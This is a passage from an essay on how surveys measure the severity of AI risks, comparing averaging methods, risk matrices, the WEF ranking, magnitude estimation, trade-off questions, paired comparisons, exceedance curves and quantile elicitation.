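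The mean does have an advantage over the probability of catastrophe because it also reflects outcomes at the first four levels. A risk that regularly kills 100,000 people would never count as a catastrophe on this rubric, but it would raise the mean.

### Three risks at 3.49

Three of the 24 risks tied for first place, with a mean severity of 3.49. The table shows the five highest means under business as usual.

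| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 84 |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 68 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 71 |

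The experts put 4.9 percentage points less at level 5 for competition between developers than for dangerous capabilities, so they must have made up the difference lower on the scale. Moving 4.9 points from level 5 to level 4 lowers the mean by 0.049, and moving another 4.9 points from level 3 to level 4 cancels this out. But the first change replaces death tolls above a million with smaller ones, while the second replaces tolls below 100 with larger ones.

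The difference in catastrophe probabilities and the ranking by means may both be noise. All five means are within 0.05 of each other, which is the difference made by moving 5 of an expert's 100 points by one level.

The choice of measure also affects which risks readers hear about. Experts gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information, yet only false information is among the top five risks by mean severity. The study's executive summary names four of the five risks in the table as the most severe but omits competition between developers, which tied for first.

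Under pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from the tied risks falls to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, but to 7% for competition between developers. A regulator deciding where the danger will persist would learn more from those figures than from the tie.

### Means, medians and geometric means

When respondents give probabilities, there are no level numbers to average, but the answers may differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction as 1 in 10 million, 1 in 10,000, 1%, 5% and 40%. The geometric mean of these answers is the fifth root of their product.

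| Summary | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | About 740 million |
| Median | 1% | 80 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | About 9 million |

The mean is the right probability for someone who thinks that exactly one of the five answers is correct and has no idea which. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it describes the group's opinion but may not be a good estimate of the risk. The geometric mean gives the typical order of magnitude of the answers.

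Each summary leaves out some information. The 40% answer contributes 8 of the mean's 9.2 percentage points, and the two lowest answers could be anything below 1 in 10,000 without visibly changing the mean. The median does not depend on how extreme the answers on either side of it are. If the lowest answer fell from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion, the mean and median would stay the same, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.03%.

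### The dispute over pooling

Forecasters disagree about which average to use when they want one probability to act on. Many favour the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. For the five answers above, this method gives 0.13% when converted back to a probability, close to the ordinary geometric mean. The two methods differ more when probabilities are high.

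One argument for taking the geometric mean of experts' odds is that the result is the same whether the update on new evidence comes before or after the averaging. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 10%, and new evidence should then multiply both experts' odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives 25% in either order. The ordinary mean of the probabilities gives 31% if the experts update first and 37% if the researcher averages first. Advocates also cite two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median. But such comparisons need questions with known outcomes, and there are none about extinction.

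The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the ordinary mean. It considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds converts to a probability of 3.2%.

The gap is much wider when the experts are further apart. If one puts a catastrophe at 50% and the other at one in a trillion, the geometric mean is less than one in a million. Anyone who thinks the first expert has an even chance of being right should put the risk at about 25%, and would be reckless to act on the lower figure. If instead each expert has useful but partial evidence, there is no reason to treat one as entirely right and the other as entirely wrong, so the ordinary mean is much less appealing.

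### Zeros and whole percentages

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other answers are. Researchers can leave zeros out or replace them with a small number, but then the result depends on what they do. If a sixth person joins the group above and answers zero, the geometric mean is:

- 0.11% if the researcher leaves out the zero
- 0.035% if the researcher replaces it with 1 in a million
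- 0.001% if the researcher replaces it with 1 in a quadrillion

The mean falls only from 9.2% to 7.7%, and the median from 1% to 0.5%. A few zeros lower the geometric mean less in larger groups. Replacing the seven zeros among the 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in a million would lower the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.4. Answers of 100% create the opposite problem for the geometric mean of odds, because their odds are infinite.

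The answer format can have the same effect as a researcher's treatment of zeros. Suppose the original five people had to enter whole percentages. If the two lowest rounded up to 1%, the mean would rise slightly to 9.6% and the median would still be 1%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0.11% to 2.9%. If they rounded down, the geometric mean would be zero. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on distinctions between small probabilities, which a percentage format may not let people make. Many people find these distinctions hard to make in any format, as the public's shift from 2% to 1 in 30 million suggests.

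### How far apart the tournament's answers were

The tournament's forecasts spread over a much wider range than the five invented answers. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster answer was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% does not reflect this spread. Half of them were at or below it, and many of those differed from one another by several orders of magnitude. An answer of 0.3% and an answer of one in a trillion had the same effect on the median because both were below it.

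The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Apart from two much lower ones, they were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. But the experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, which the median of 0.02% does not show.

A wide spread also pulls the mean away from the median. Suppose the logarithms of the answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that about two thirds of people are within a factor of ten of the median. If the median is 1 in 10,000, the mean will be about 14 times as high. Two newspapers could appear to disagree about the danger because one reported the survey's mean and the other its median.

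The mean is the most natural starting point for a decision that depends on expected deaths, provided the researcher has checked how much of it comes from a few high answers. The median is better for reporting what a typical respondent thinks. The geometric mean makes most sense for answers from people who can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance, which may be true of some superforecasters but is doubtful for the public.

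### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown in green, yellow or red. Some organisations multiply the two category numbers.

Multiplying probability and severity scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. With five equal probability bands and the five Delphi severity levels, a 90% chance of serious injuries without deaths scores 5 × 2 = 10, while a 15% chance of more than a million deaths scores 1 × 5 = 5.

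The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that better-chosen categories can't remove the problem entirely. He measured probability and severity from 0 to 1 and defined the size of a risk as one multiplied by the other. In his simplest matrix, the dividing line on each side is at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below the line, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Now consider risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75:

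| Probability | Severity | Size of risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

The low-rated risk is the largest of the three. Among all risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, every low-rated one is larger than 0.125 and every medium-rated one is smaller. Anyone who used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium risk from this group would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

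Cox also proved that a green cell can't share an edge with a red one if every red risk is to be larger than every green risk. Suppose the two cells cover the same probability band, and the red cell covers higher severities. A risk just inside the green cell, near the top of the band, has almost the same severity as a risk just inside the red cell, near the bottom of the band, but a higher probability, so the green risk is larger. Putting a yellow cell between them avoids this error, but yellow risks can still be larger than some red ones or smaller than some green ones. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

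His worst case requires severe risks to be less probable than mild ones. This reasonably describes AI risks, because small accidents are far more common than disasters. The matrix does much less harm when the most severe risks are also the most probable, but in that case the ranking is almost always clear without it.

E. S. Levine replied in 2012 that logarithmic categories would remove some of these problems. If each category covers a factor of ten, the user can add the two category numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Two risks are then always ranked correctly if their totals differ by 2 or more, but may still be misranked if the totals differ by 1, because each cell covers risks that differ by a factor of up to 100.

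This is an improvement, but it needs a large grid. Covering one death to eight billion takes ten categories, and covering probabilities from 1 in 10 million to certainty takes seven, which makes 70 cells. A designer who saves space by merging everything above a million deaths again loses the distinction between a million deaths and eight billion. The Delphi study avoided matrices by asking for a probability at every level of severity, but taking the mean then discarded much of the information the experts had given.

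### The World Economic Forum's ranking

Other surveys leave respondents to combine probability and severity in their heads. The best known is probably the World Economic Forum's annual Global Risks Perception Survey. The latest results are in the *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked respondents from business, universities, governments and other organisations to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks.

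The World Economic Forum asked survey respondents to score each risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. It told them to consider the effects on people, the economy and environmental resources worldwide, then took a simple average of the scores. In all, 1,105 people rated at least one risk.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years, with a mean of 3.50, and 5th over ten years, with a mean of 5.28, the largest rise in rank of any risk.

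A "likely impact" score could measure either severity or expected harm. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents see the danger as distant, which would make the score partly a judgment of probability. But respondents could also expect the AI systems of 2035 to be capable of much worse accidents than those of 2027, which would be a judgment of severity.

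Rankings are also a poor guide to the distance between risks. Over ten years, AI in 5th place was 0.16 points ahead of societal polarisation in 9th, an average of 0.04 points per place. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, sampling error alone would give each mean a margin of about 0.09, so AI's exact rank is uncertain. Its lead of 0.71 points over geoeconomic confrontation, in 19th place, is much less likely to be due to sampling error. A risk can even fall in the ranking while its score rises. Polarisation scored 4.65 over two years and 5.12 over ten, but dropped from 3rd place to 9th because other risks rose more.

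The list of risks affects the ranking too. Extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical change to Earth's natural systems took the first three places over ten years. If the survey had combined them into a single environmental risk that still came first, AI would have ranked 3rd with no change in respondents' views. The list probably lowered AI's two-year rank as well, because AI contributes to misinformation, which came 2nd, and cyber insecurity, which came 6th. As the World Economic Forum acknowledges, respondents may have counted some of AI's harms under other headings, so 30th place doesn't mean they expected little harm from AI.

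The best-supported finding about AI is the increase of 1.78 points between the two-year and ten-year periods, because both scores come from the same survey and use the same scale. Even this figure assumes that the steps from 1 to 7 are equal. Readers can check whether that assumption matters, because the World Economic Forum published the share of respondents who chose each score. If, for every score above 1, a larger share chose that score or higher for ten years than for two, there is an increase however unequal the steps are. It would still be an increase in perceived risk among people the organisation chose to ask, and it would not show how many deaths or dollars separate a 3 from a 5.

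AI ranked much higher in the short term when respondents instead chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, coming 8th with 4% of the choices. That question covered a shorter period and was more directly about probability. But counting first choices also favours risks that alarm a minority, whose scores are diluted by everyone else's in a mean. In a separate survey, the organisation asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and came first in three.

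## Alternatives to rating scales

Ratings can show that one AI risk is considered worse than another, but not how much worse. Researchers could instead ask respondents to give any number they like, weigh an outcome against a number of deaths, say which of two outcomes is worse, or estimate the chance of reaching each of several death tolls. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from research on crime, court awards and health. None of the AI surveys described so far compared them with a rating scale.

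### Magnitude estimation

In magnitude estimation, the method behind Stevens's power law, the researcher usually assigns a number, called the modulus, to one item, and people judge other items relative to it. A survey about AI could ask: "Suppose the severity of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people is 10. What number would you give to an AI-designed virus that kills one million? If it seems five times as severe, write 50." There is no highest answer, so respondents who think two billion deaths are worse than two million can always give them a higher number.

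The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used magnitude estimation in 1964 to measure the seriousness of crimes. Wolfgang and three colleagues later used it in a much larger study, the National Survey of Crime Severity. In 1977, interviewers told 60,000 American adults that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10, and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion. Each person rated 25 of the 204 items. The team combined the answers and expressed each score as a multiple of the score for stealing one dollar. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the study in 1985.

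The scores ran from 0.2 for a child playing truant to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people. Five items differed only in what happened after someone planted a bomb in a public building:

| Outcome of the bomb | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody injured | 24.5 |
| 20 people injured, none needing treatment | 30.5 |
| One person injured, not needing treatment | 33.0 |
| One person killed | 43.9 |
| 20 people killed | 72.1 |

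A bomb that injured 20 people scored lower than a bomb that injured one. The team's explanation is that nobody saw all 204 items, so people who rated the bomb with 20 injuries may not have seen the bomb with one injury to compare it with.

Removing the ceiling also didn't stop people from being numb to large death tolls. Twenty deaths scored only 1.6 times as high as one. Part of each score is for planting the bomb, and subtracting the 24.5 given to a harmless explosion raises the ratio to 2.5. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.30 in Stevens's law, close to the 0.32 from the experiment on war deaths. If the same exponent applied to AI disasters, a million deaths would seem about 60 times as bad as one. Magnitude estimates are therefore a poor substitute for death tolls for anyone who believes that every death counts equally.

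### Why people with the same ranking give different numbers

Without a modulus, each person has to invent a unit. If *s* is how severe an outcome seems and *u* is the person's own unit, then:

answer = *u* × *s*

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, give an example in which one person rates two items 200 and 500, and another rates them 10 and 25. Both people think the second item is 2.5 times as large as the first. Suppose the first item is a cyberattack and the second is a pandemic, but the first person rates only the cyberattack and the second person rates only the pandemic. The ratings are then 200 and 25, so the cyberattack seems eight times as severe, although both people think the pandemic is worse.

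When everyone rates the same items, a researcher can remove *u* by dividing each person's answers by that person's average. American juries can't do this when they award punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, because a jury normally sees one case and has to choose a sum of money with no upper limit. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether this makes awards unpredictable. Their 1997 paper describes the same experiment less technically.

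The team recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten cases in which a company's product had injured a customer. There were 28 versions of the cases. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it deserved punishment. A third group chose an award in dollars. The researchers drew random "juries" of 12 people, took each jury's median response, and checked how well two sets of juries agreed about the 28 cases.

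| Type of answer | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation with 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and the three ethnic groups in the study put the cases in almost the same order of deserved punishment, so the disagreement over dollars did not come from different views about which companies had behaved worst. But for one case, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. The punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's median awards better than small juries' own dollar awards did. When the team converted ratings into dollars with a formula based on the whole sample, the error in a typical case fell by more than half.

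This is strong evidence that unbounded answers are noisier, but it doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. People awarded about $1 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, because a fine that ruins a small firm may hardly affect a large one. Company size had no significant effect on the 0-to-6 ratings, so the dollar awards contained information that was missing from the ratings. A few enormous awards also strongly influence a correlation in dollars, and Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable. The oil company Exxon paid for the study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which may be relevant.

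Discussion doesn't seem to make people's judgments more consistent. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews about twenty jury experiments by some of the same researchers and reports that deliberation made awards larger and more variable. Giving people examples for comparison helps more. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people first saw typical awards for similar injuries. But examples can also act as anchors, so a survey that asked people to rate outcomes relative to one AI accident would need to check whether a different accident gave the same ratios between ratings.

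### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question measures severity in a unit everybody understands, usually deaths. For example, a researcher might ask, "One AI disaster puts a country of 50 million people under a permanent dictatorship but kills nobody. Another kills people in a similar country but leaves its government intact. How many deaths would make the two equally bad?" Someone who answers two million has given the dictatorship a severity of two million deaths.

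Many people find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to put a number on one. A researcher can ask whether a lasting authoritarian takeover would be worse than 10,000 deaths, and then ask the same about one million or 100 million. If a respondent considers it worse than one million deaths but not as bad as 100 million, its severity for them lies between those figures. This would be a good way to test the Delphi study's decision to put such a takeover at the same level as one million deaths.

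Health researchers use similar questions to compare illness with death. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, surveyed adults in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of them chose which of two health programmes had done more good. One had saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other had saved a larger number, *N*, from a lifelong but non-fatal one. Someone who considers the programmes equal is treating the non-fatal illness as 1,000/*N* as bad as death, so an *N* of 5,000 gives it a weight of 0.2.

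The answers depended surprisingly little on *N*. When *N* rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share who chose the second programme rose by only 12 percentage points among people with less education and 19 points among those with the most. Choosing the second programme makes sense if the illness has a weight above 0.67 when *N* is 1,500, or above 0.1 when *N* is 10,000. If the answers are taken literally, no more than about a fifth of respondents gave a typical illness a weight between 0.1 and 0.67. It is more likely that many respondents chose the programme that sounded better and paid little attention to the number. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the method may not suit web surveys of the general public. In an earlier web survey, where 93% of respondents had higher education, answers were more sensitive to the numbers, so AI experts might also do better.

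Some people refuse to make the trade, perhaps because they think it is immoral to weigh lives against democracy. Economists call such answers protest responses and know them from surveys that ask how much people would pay for a public service. In *An Examination of Consistency in the Incremental Approach to Willingness to Pay*, a study of dental care, 135 participants gave 423 protest responses. Only 21 people, or 2.7% of the sample, protested about all five services, so most of the protesters were willing to put a price on at least one. A question about millions of deaths would probably provoke more refusals.

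How researchers treat refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose 100 people say how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Thirty answer 10,000, thirty answer one million, twenty answer 100 million, and twenty insist that no number of deaths would be as bad. If the researcher drops the last group, the geometric mean is about 560,000 deaths. If the researcher records their answer as eight billion, it is 3.8 million. The median is one million either way, though with enough refusals it would change too.

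*Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* reports that studies have handled protest responses in different ways. A survey should at least separate people who object to the question from people who can't answer it, as *Multi-country willingness to pay study on road-traffic environmental health effects* does with its "protest vote" and "don't know" answers. Researchers can also check whether the trade-offs people make match their stated principles. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains for children and adults, flags anyone who says children should have priority but then values both groups equally. It treats these cases cautiously because the apparent contradiction may have a good explanation.

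Asking people to give up years of their own lives, rather than to trade off other people's deaths, might avoid some refusals. *Trading people versus trading time* describes interviews that used both kinds of question for paralysis, breathlessness and leg pain. A version for AI could ask how many years of a 50-year life someone would give up to avoid living under total surveillance. The answer would measure the harm to one person, so the researcher would still have to decide how to add it up across a population.

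### Paired comparisons

Respondents don't need numbers at all if they only have to choose the worse of two outcomes: "Which would be worse, a month without electricity across Europe or a permanent dictatorship in one large country?" After many people have judged many pairs, a statistical model can place all the outcomes on one scale. In the version that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each outcome has a positive score *s*, and the probability that a respondent considers A worse than B is:

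*s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B)

Suppose 75% of respondents consider the dictatorship worse than the blackout, and 80% consider an engineered pandemic worse than the dictatorship. If the blackout scores 1, the dictatorship scores 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. The pandemic scores 12, because 12/(12 + 3) = 80%. The model predicts that 12/13 of respondents, or 92%, will consider the pandemic worse than the blackout. If only 70% do, a single scale of badness doesn't describe their judgments well.

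These scores have no absolute size. Multiplying all three by 1,000 leaves every predicted percentage the same, so the data can't show whether the blackout is a nuisance or a catastrophe. A pandemic with four times the dictatorship's score is also not necessarily four times as bad, because the ratio depends on how many respondents pick the pandemic as worse. Almost everyone would agree that 1.1 million deaths are worse than one million, so the scores of these two disasters would be very far apart. Paired comparisons are therefore most useful for outcomes that differ in kind, such as a blackout and a dictatorship, where it isn't obvious which is worse.

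The largest test of the method comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health people lose to different illnesses and injuries. It needs a disability weight for each condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. With a weight of 0.05, living with a condition for 20 years counts the same as losing one year of life. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, estimated weights for 220 conditions by showing people short descriptions of two individuals and asking which one was healthier. They collected 379,492 comparisons from 13,902 people in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and another 16,328 people online, and analysed them with a model very similar to Bradley and Terry's.

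People with little or no schooling could answer the questions, and the results were similar across countries. Each survey's results correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But the comparisons could not show how bad any condition was relative to death. Salomon and colleagues needed trade-off questions for that, and they asked them of only some of the online respondents. They point out that the study can therefore show whether people in different countries agree on how bad illnesses are relative to each other, but not relative to death.

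Individual answers were less consistent than the averages. When Haagsma and colleagues gave some respondents the same pair twice in one survey, about 75% chose the same person both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise, but a small expert panel provides fewer answers to average. The 24 risks in the Delphi study would make 276 pairs. If all 272 experts judged 15 pairs each, every pair would get about 15 answers and every risk would appear in 340 comparisons. That might be enough for a fairly stable scale, but many experts would have to judge risks outside their fields.

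The wording of the descriptions had a large effect. In the project's next round, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) reported that the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the team added the psychological effects of social isolation to the description. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when the description mentioned incontinence. "Authoritarian takeover" is far vaguer than either condition, so a survey of AI harms would have to specify who loses which rights and for how long.

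Salomon and colleagues obtained almost the same results whether both conditions in a pair lasted a week or a lifetime. This is reassuring for a health survey, where both people in a pair have their condition for the same time. But in an AI survey, one outcome might be permanent and the other temporary, and researchers would need to know whether respondents took that difference into account.

Researchers could tie the scale to absolute amounts of harm by including a few disasters with stated death tolls, such as 10,000, one million and 100 million. If half of respondents thought a dictatorship worse than one million deaths and half thought it less bad, its typical severity would be equivalent to one million deaths. This is a simpler trade-off question, so some people would still refuse, and others might ignore the number, as the Europeans did.

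### Exceedance curves

Insurers use exceedance curves for storms and earthquakes. These curves give the chance of reaching each of several levels of harm. A survey question about AI in the same form might read: "By the end of 2030, what is the chance that AI will have caused at least 100 deaths? At least 10,000? One million? 100 million? The death of everyone?"

The probability of at least a given number of deaths can't rise as that number rises, because any future with at least 100 million deaths also has at least one million. Someone who answers 1% for at least one million and 2% for at least 100 million has implied a probability of −1% for the tolls in between. An online survey can flag such answers immediately and ask the person to reconsider.

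Subtracting each answer from the one before it gives the probability that the death toll falls in each range. Multiplying that probability by the lowest and highest death tolls in the range gives lower and upper bounds on the range's contribution to expected deaths. The table shows these calculations for an invented respondent.

| Deaths | Chance of at least this many | Chance of stopping before the next level | Minimum expected deaths | Maximum expected deaths |
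|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 40% | 28% | 28 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 9% | 900 | 90,000 |
| 1 million | 3% | 2.5% | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 0.4% | 400,000 | 32 million |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 million | 8 million |
| Total | | 100% | 8.4 million | 42.6 million |

The respondent therefore expects between 8.4 million and 42.6 million deaths, about a fivefold range. If the survey had asked only about one million deaths, the answer of 3% would have been compatible with anything from 30,000 to 240 million expected deaths. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the range between 100 million deaths and extinction. If the respondent also put the chance of at least one billion deaths at 0.2%, the estimate would narrow to between 9.3 million and 21.6 million expected deaths.

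The curve's main weakness is that the smallest probabilities matter most. Extinction has a probability of 0.1% here but accounts for about 95% of the minimum. If the respondent had answered 0.01%, the minimum would have been 1.3 million, with no change in the maximum. Many people can't reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and listing the death tolls could anchor their answers. Partition dependence might also be severe if people treated every level as a separate yes-or-no question. If *w*, the pull towards equal shares, were 0.24 as in the earlier illustration, an answer of 0.1% for extinction would become 12%, which is nearly a billion expected deaths.

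The question must also define exactly what it counts. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, require a quantity to be defined well enough that its true value could be determined, at least in principle. "Deaths caused by AI" does not meet this standard, because respondents can't tell whether to add up small accidents or consider only single disasters, or whether a pandemic counts if its designer used AI for some of the work. Even a well-defined curve for deaths leaves out lost rights and lost money, which would each need their own curve.

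### Asking for death tolls instead of probabilities

A survey can instead fix the probabilities and ask respondents for the death tolls, which are called quantiles. A respondent's median is the toll they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their 95th percentile is the toll they think has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. This way, the survey doesn't suggest any death toll to respondents.

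Rhodes and colleagues used this approach in their study of flawed medical trials. Each of the 12 experts marked a range that they thought was as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The researchers asked for this range, which covers the middle half of an expert's probability, because people judge such ranges better than ones that require near certainty. They then assumed that each expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the range extended 0.67 standard deviations on either side of the mean. They combined the experts' answers by taking the median of the 12 means and the median of the 12 standard deviations, so that extreme opinions wouldn't dominate.

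Suppose an expert gives a middle range (25th to 75th percentile) of 10,000 to one million deaths for a serious AI accident. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 4 and 6, so a bell curve fitted to them has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1/0.67, or about 1.5. The median is 100,000 deaths, but the average implied by the curve is roughly 37 million. More than half of that average comes from death tolls above eight billion, which are impossible. Quantiles near the middle are therefore a poor guide to expected deaths, which depend on the shape the researcher assumes for the extremes.

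Roger Cooke's classical method, an established protocol for collecting expert estimates, also tests the experts' accuracy. Experts usually give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. They also answer "seed" questions whose true answers the researcher knows or will soon learn. With 20 seed questions, an expert's ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain about 18 of the true values. Experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow get more weight in the combined result. Seed questions about AI could cover cybercrime losses or reported accidents, but accuracy on those might not carry over to disasters that have never happened.

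SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead of scores. Experts first give their quantiles privately. A facilitator then helps them discuss their reasons and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing everyone. The discussion can reveal that two experts had different events in mind, which a survey average would hide. But SHELF takes a trained facilitator and many hours, and a confident expert may sway the others.

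For AI catastrophes, an exceedance curve and a set of quantiles would work best together. With quantiles alone, the respondent in the table would give a median below 100 deaths and a 95th percentile between 10,000 and one million, and neither number would reflect the 0.1% chance of extinction. But quantiles work well for a narrower question, such as how many people would die if an AI disaster killed at least one million. The answer would supply the average missing from the top level of the Delphi scale. An expert who can't choose between two million deaths and two billion could also express that uncertainty by giving a wide range.

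### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it measures | Burden on respondents | Distortions it removes | Distortions it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Severity relative to other outcomes | One number per outcome, after practice | Ceilings, uneven steps between levels | Numbing to large tolls, effects of the other items, differences in personal units if there is no modulus |
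| Trade-off questions | Severity in deaths or years of life | A few difficult and possibly upsetting choices per outcome | Ceilings, vague labels | Refusals, inattention to numbers, anchoring on the tolls offered |
| Paired comparisons | Order and relative position, with no absolute size | About 15 easy choices each, from many people | Ceilings, personal units, differences in how people use a rating scale | Sensitivity to descriptions, exaggerated gaps between outcomes with an obvious order |
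| Exceedance curve | Probability of each level of harm, and limits for expected deaths | Five or more probabilities per risk | The single wide top category, the mixing of probability with severity | Difficulty with tiny probabilities, partition dependence, anchoring on the listed tolls |
| Quantiles | Range of plausible death tolls | Two or three numbers per quantity, plus training | Listed categories and thresholds | Overconfidence, dependence on the assumed shape of the extremes |

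## Designing and testing a survey of AI severity

Every alternative to a rating scale has its own distortions, so researchers have to decide which ones they can accept, based on how the answers will be used. For example, a government might be deciding whether to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, to make it harder for anyone to build a dangerous virus with the help of AI.

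### From a decision to a list of questions

Suppose the screening would cost $1 billion over five years and prevent 10% of the deaths from AI-assisted epidemics, and the government will spend up to $1 million to prevent one death. Screening is worth the money if the expected toll without it is above 10,000 deaths, because preventing 10% of 10,000 deaths justifies spending 1,000 × $1 million, or $1 billion. The survey therefore has to show whether the experts' estimates are above or below 10,000, but it doesn't have to rank epidemics against deepfakes. Benford and colleagues likewise want scientists to report uncertainty in a form that suits the decision-maker, and suggest starting with quick methods and refining only the uncertainties that matter most. However, a survey built for one decision may be little use for another.

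Researchers should ask about probability and severity separately, because a policy can change one without the other. Screening makes an epidemic less likely, while a stockpile of vaccines makes it less deadly. But to answer a question about severity alone, people must assume something they may doubt. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that for some questions respondents had to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Researchers could meet much of this objection by also asking how likely the assumption is and publishing both answers together.

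Deaths, financial losses and political harm also need separate questions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a respondent who gives a high chance of catastrophe means a pandemic or lost wages. Separate questions make the survey longer and give no single result, so the government has to decide how to weigh a cancelled election against lost lives.

Thresholds that begin with "at least" can't leave gaps between levels. The Delphi scale had such a gap after its pilot change, with no level for a $50 billion loss. The outcome also has to be specific. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained to Scientific American that its question about extinction didn't name a mechanism. A question about one mechanism is easier to answer but leaves out all the others, so a government worried about AI in general would need several such questions.

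A survey can split its top category into levels at 100 million deaths, one billion deaths and human extinction, which separates disasters that a single level would merge. But respondents then have to estimate some very small probabilities, and the extra levels may raise the total probability they assign to catastrophes.

The format for those small probabilities is the hardest choice. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, but warns against "1 in X" when X varies, because readers may take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. That advice is about presenting probabilities to people, whereas *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) tested ways of asking for them. In three experiments, people gave very different estimates for the same unlikely hazards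 depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing other risks for comparison did not shrink the difference. A fixed denominator such as 100,000 at least keeps one person's answers comparable, but someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million has to write about 0.003.

An answer of 0% also needs a follow-up, because it may come from someone who feels invulnerable or from someone rounding down a small number. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) point this out in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, a study of swine flu.

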